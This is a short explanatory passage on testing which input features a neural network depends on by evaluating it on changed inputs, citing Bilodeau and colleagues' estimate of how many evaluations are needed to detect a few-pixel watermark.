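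You can find out directly by running the network on changed inputs. Evaluating f(1, −5), for example, shows that the second feature matters. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many evaluations such a search needs if the output can't change faster than the input. For ten pixels, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether changing them by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect with over 90% probability and gives no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the search is practical for a suspected watermark of a few pixels but not for a whole image.
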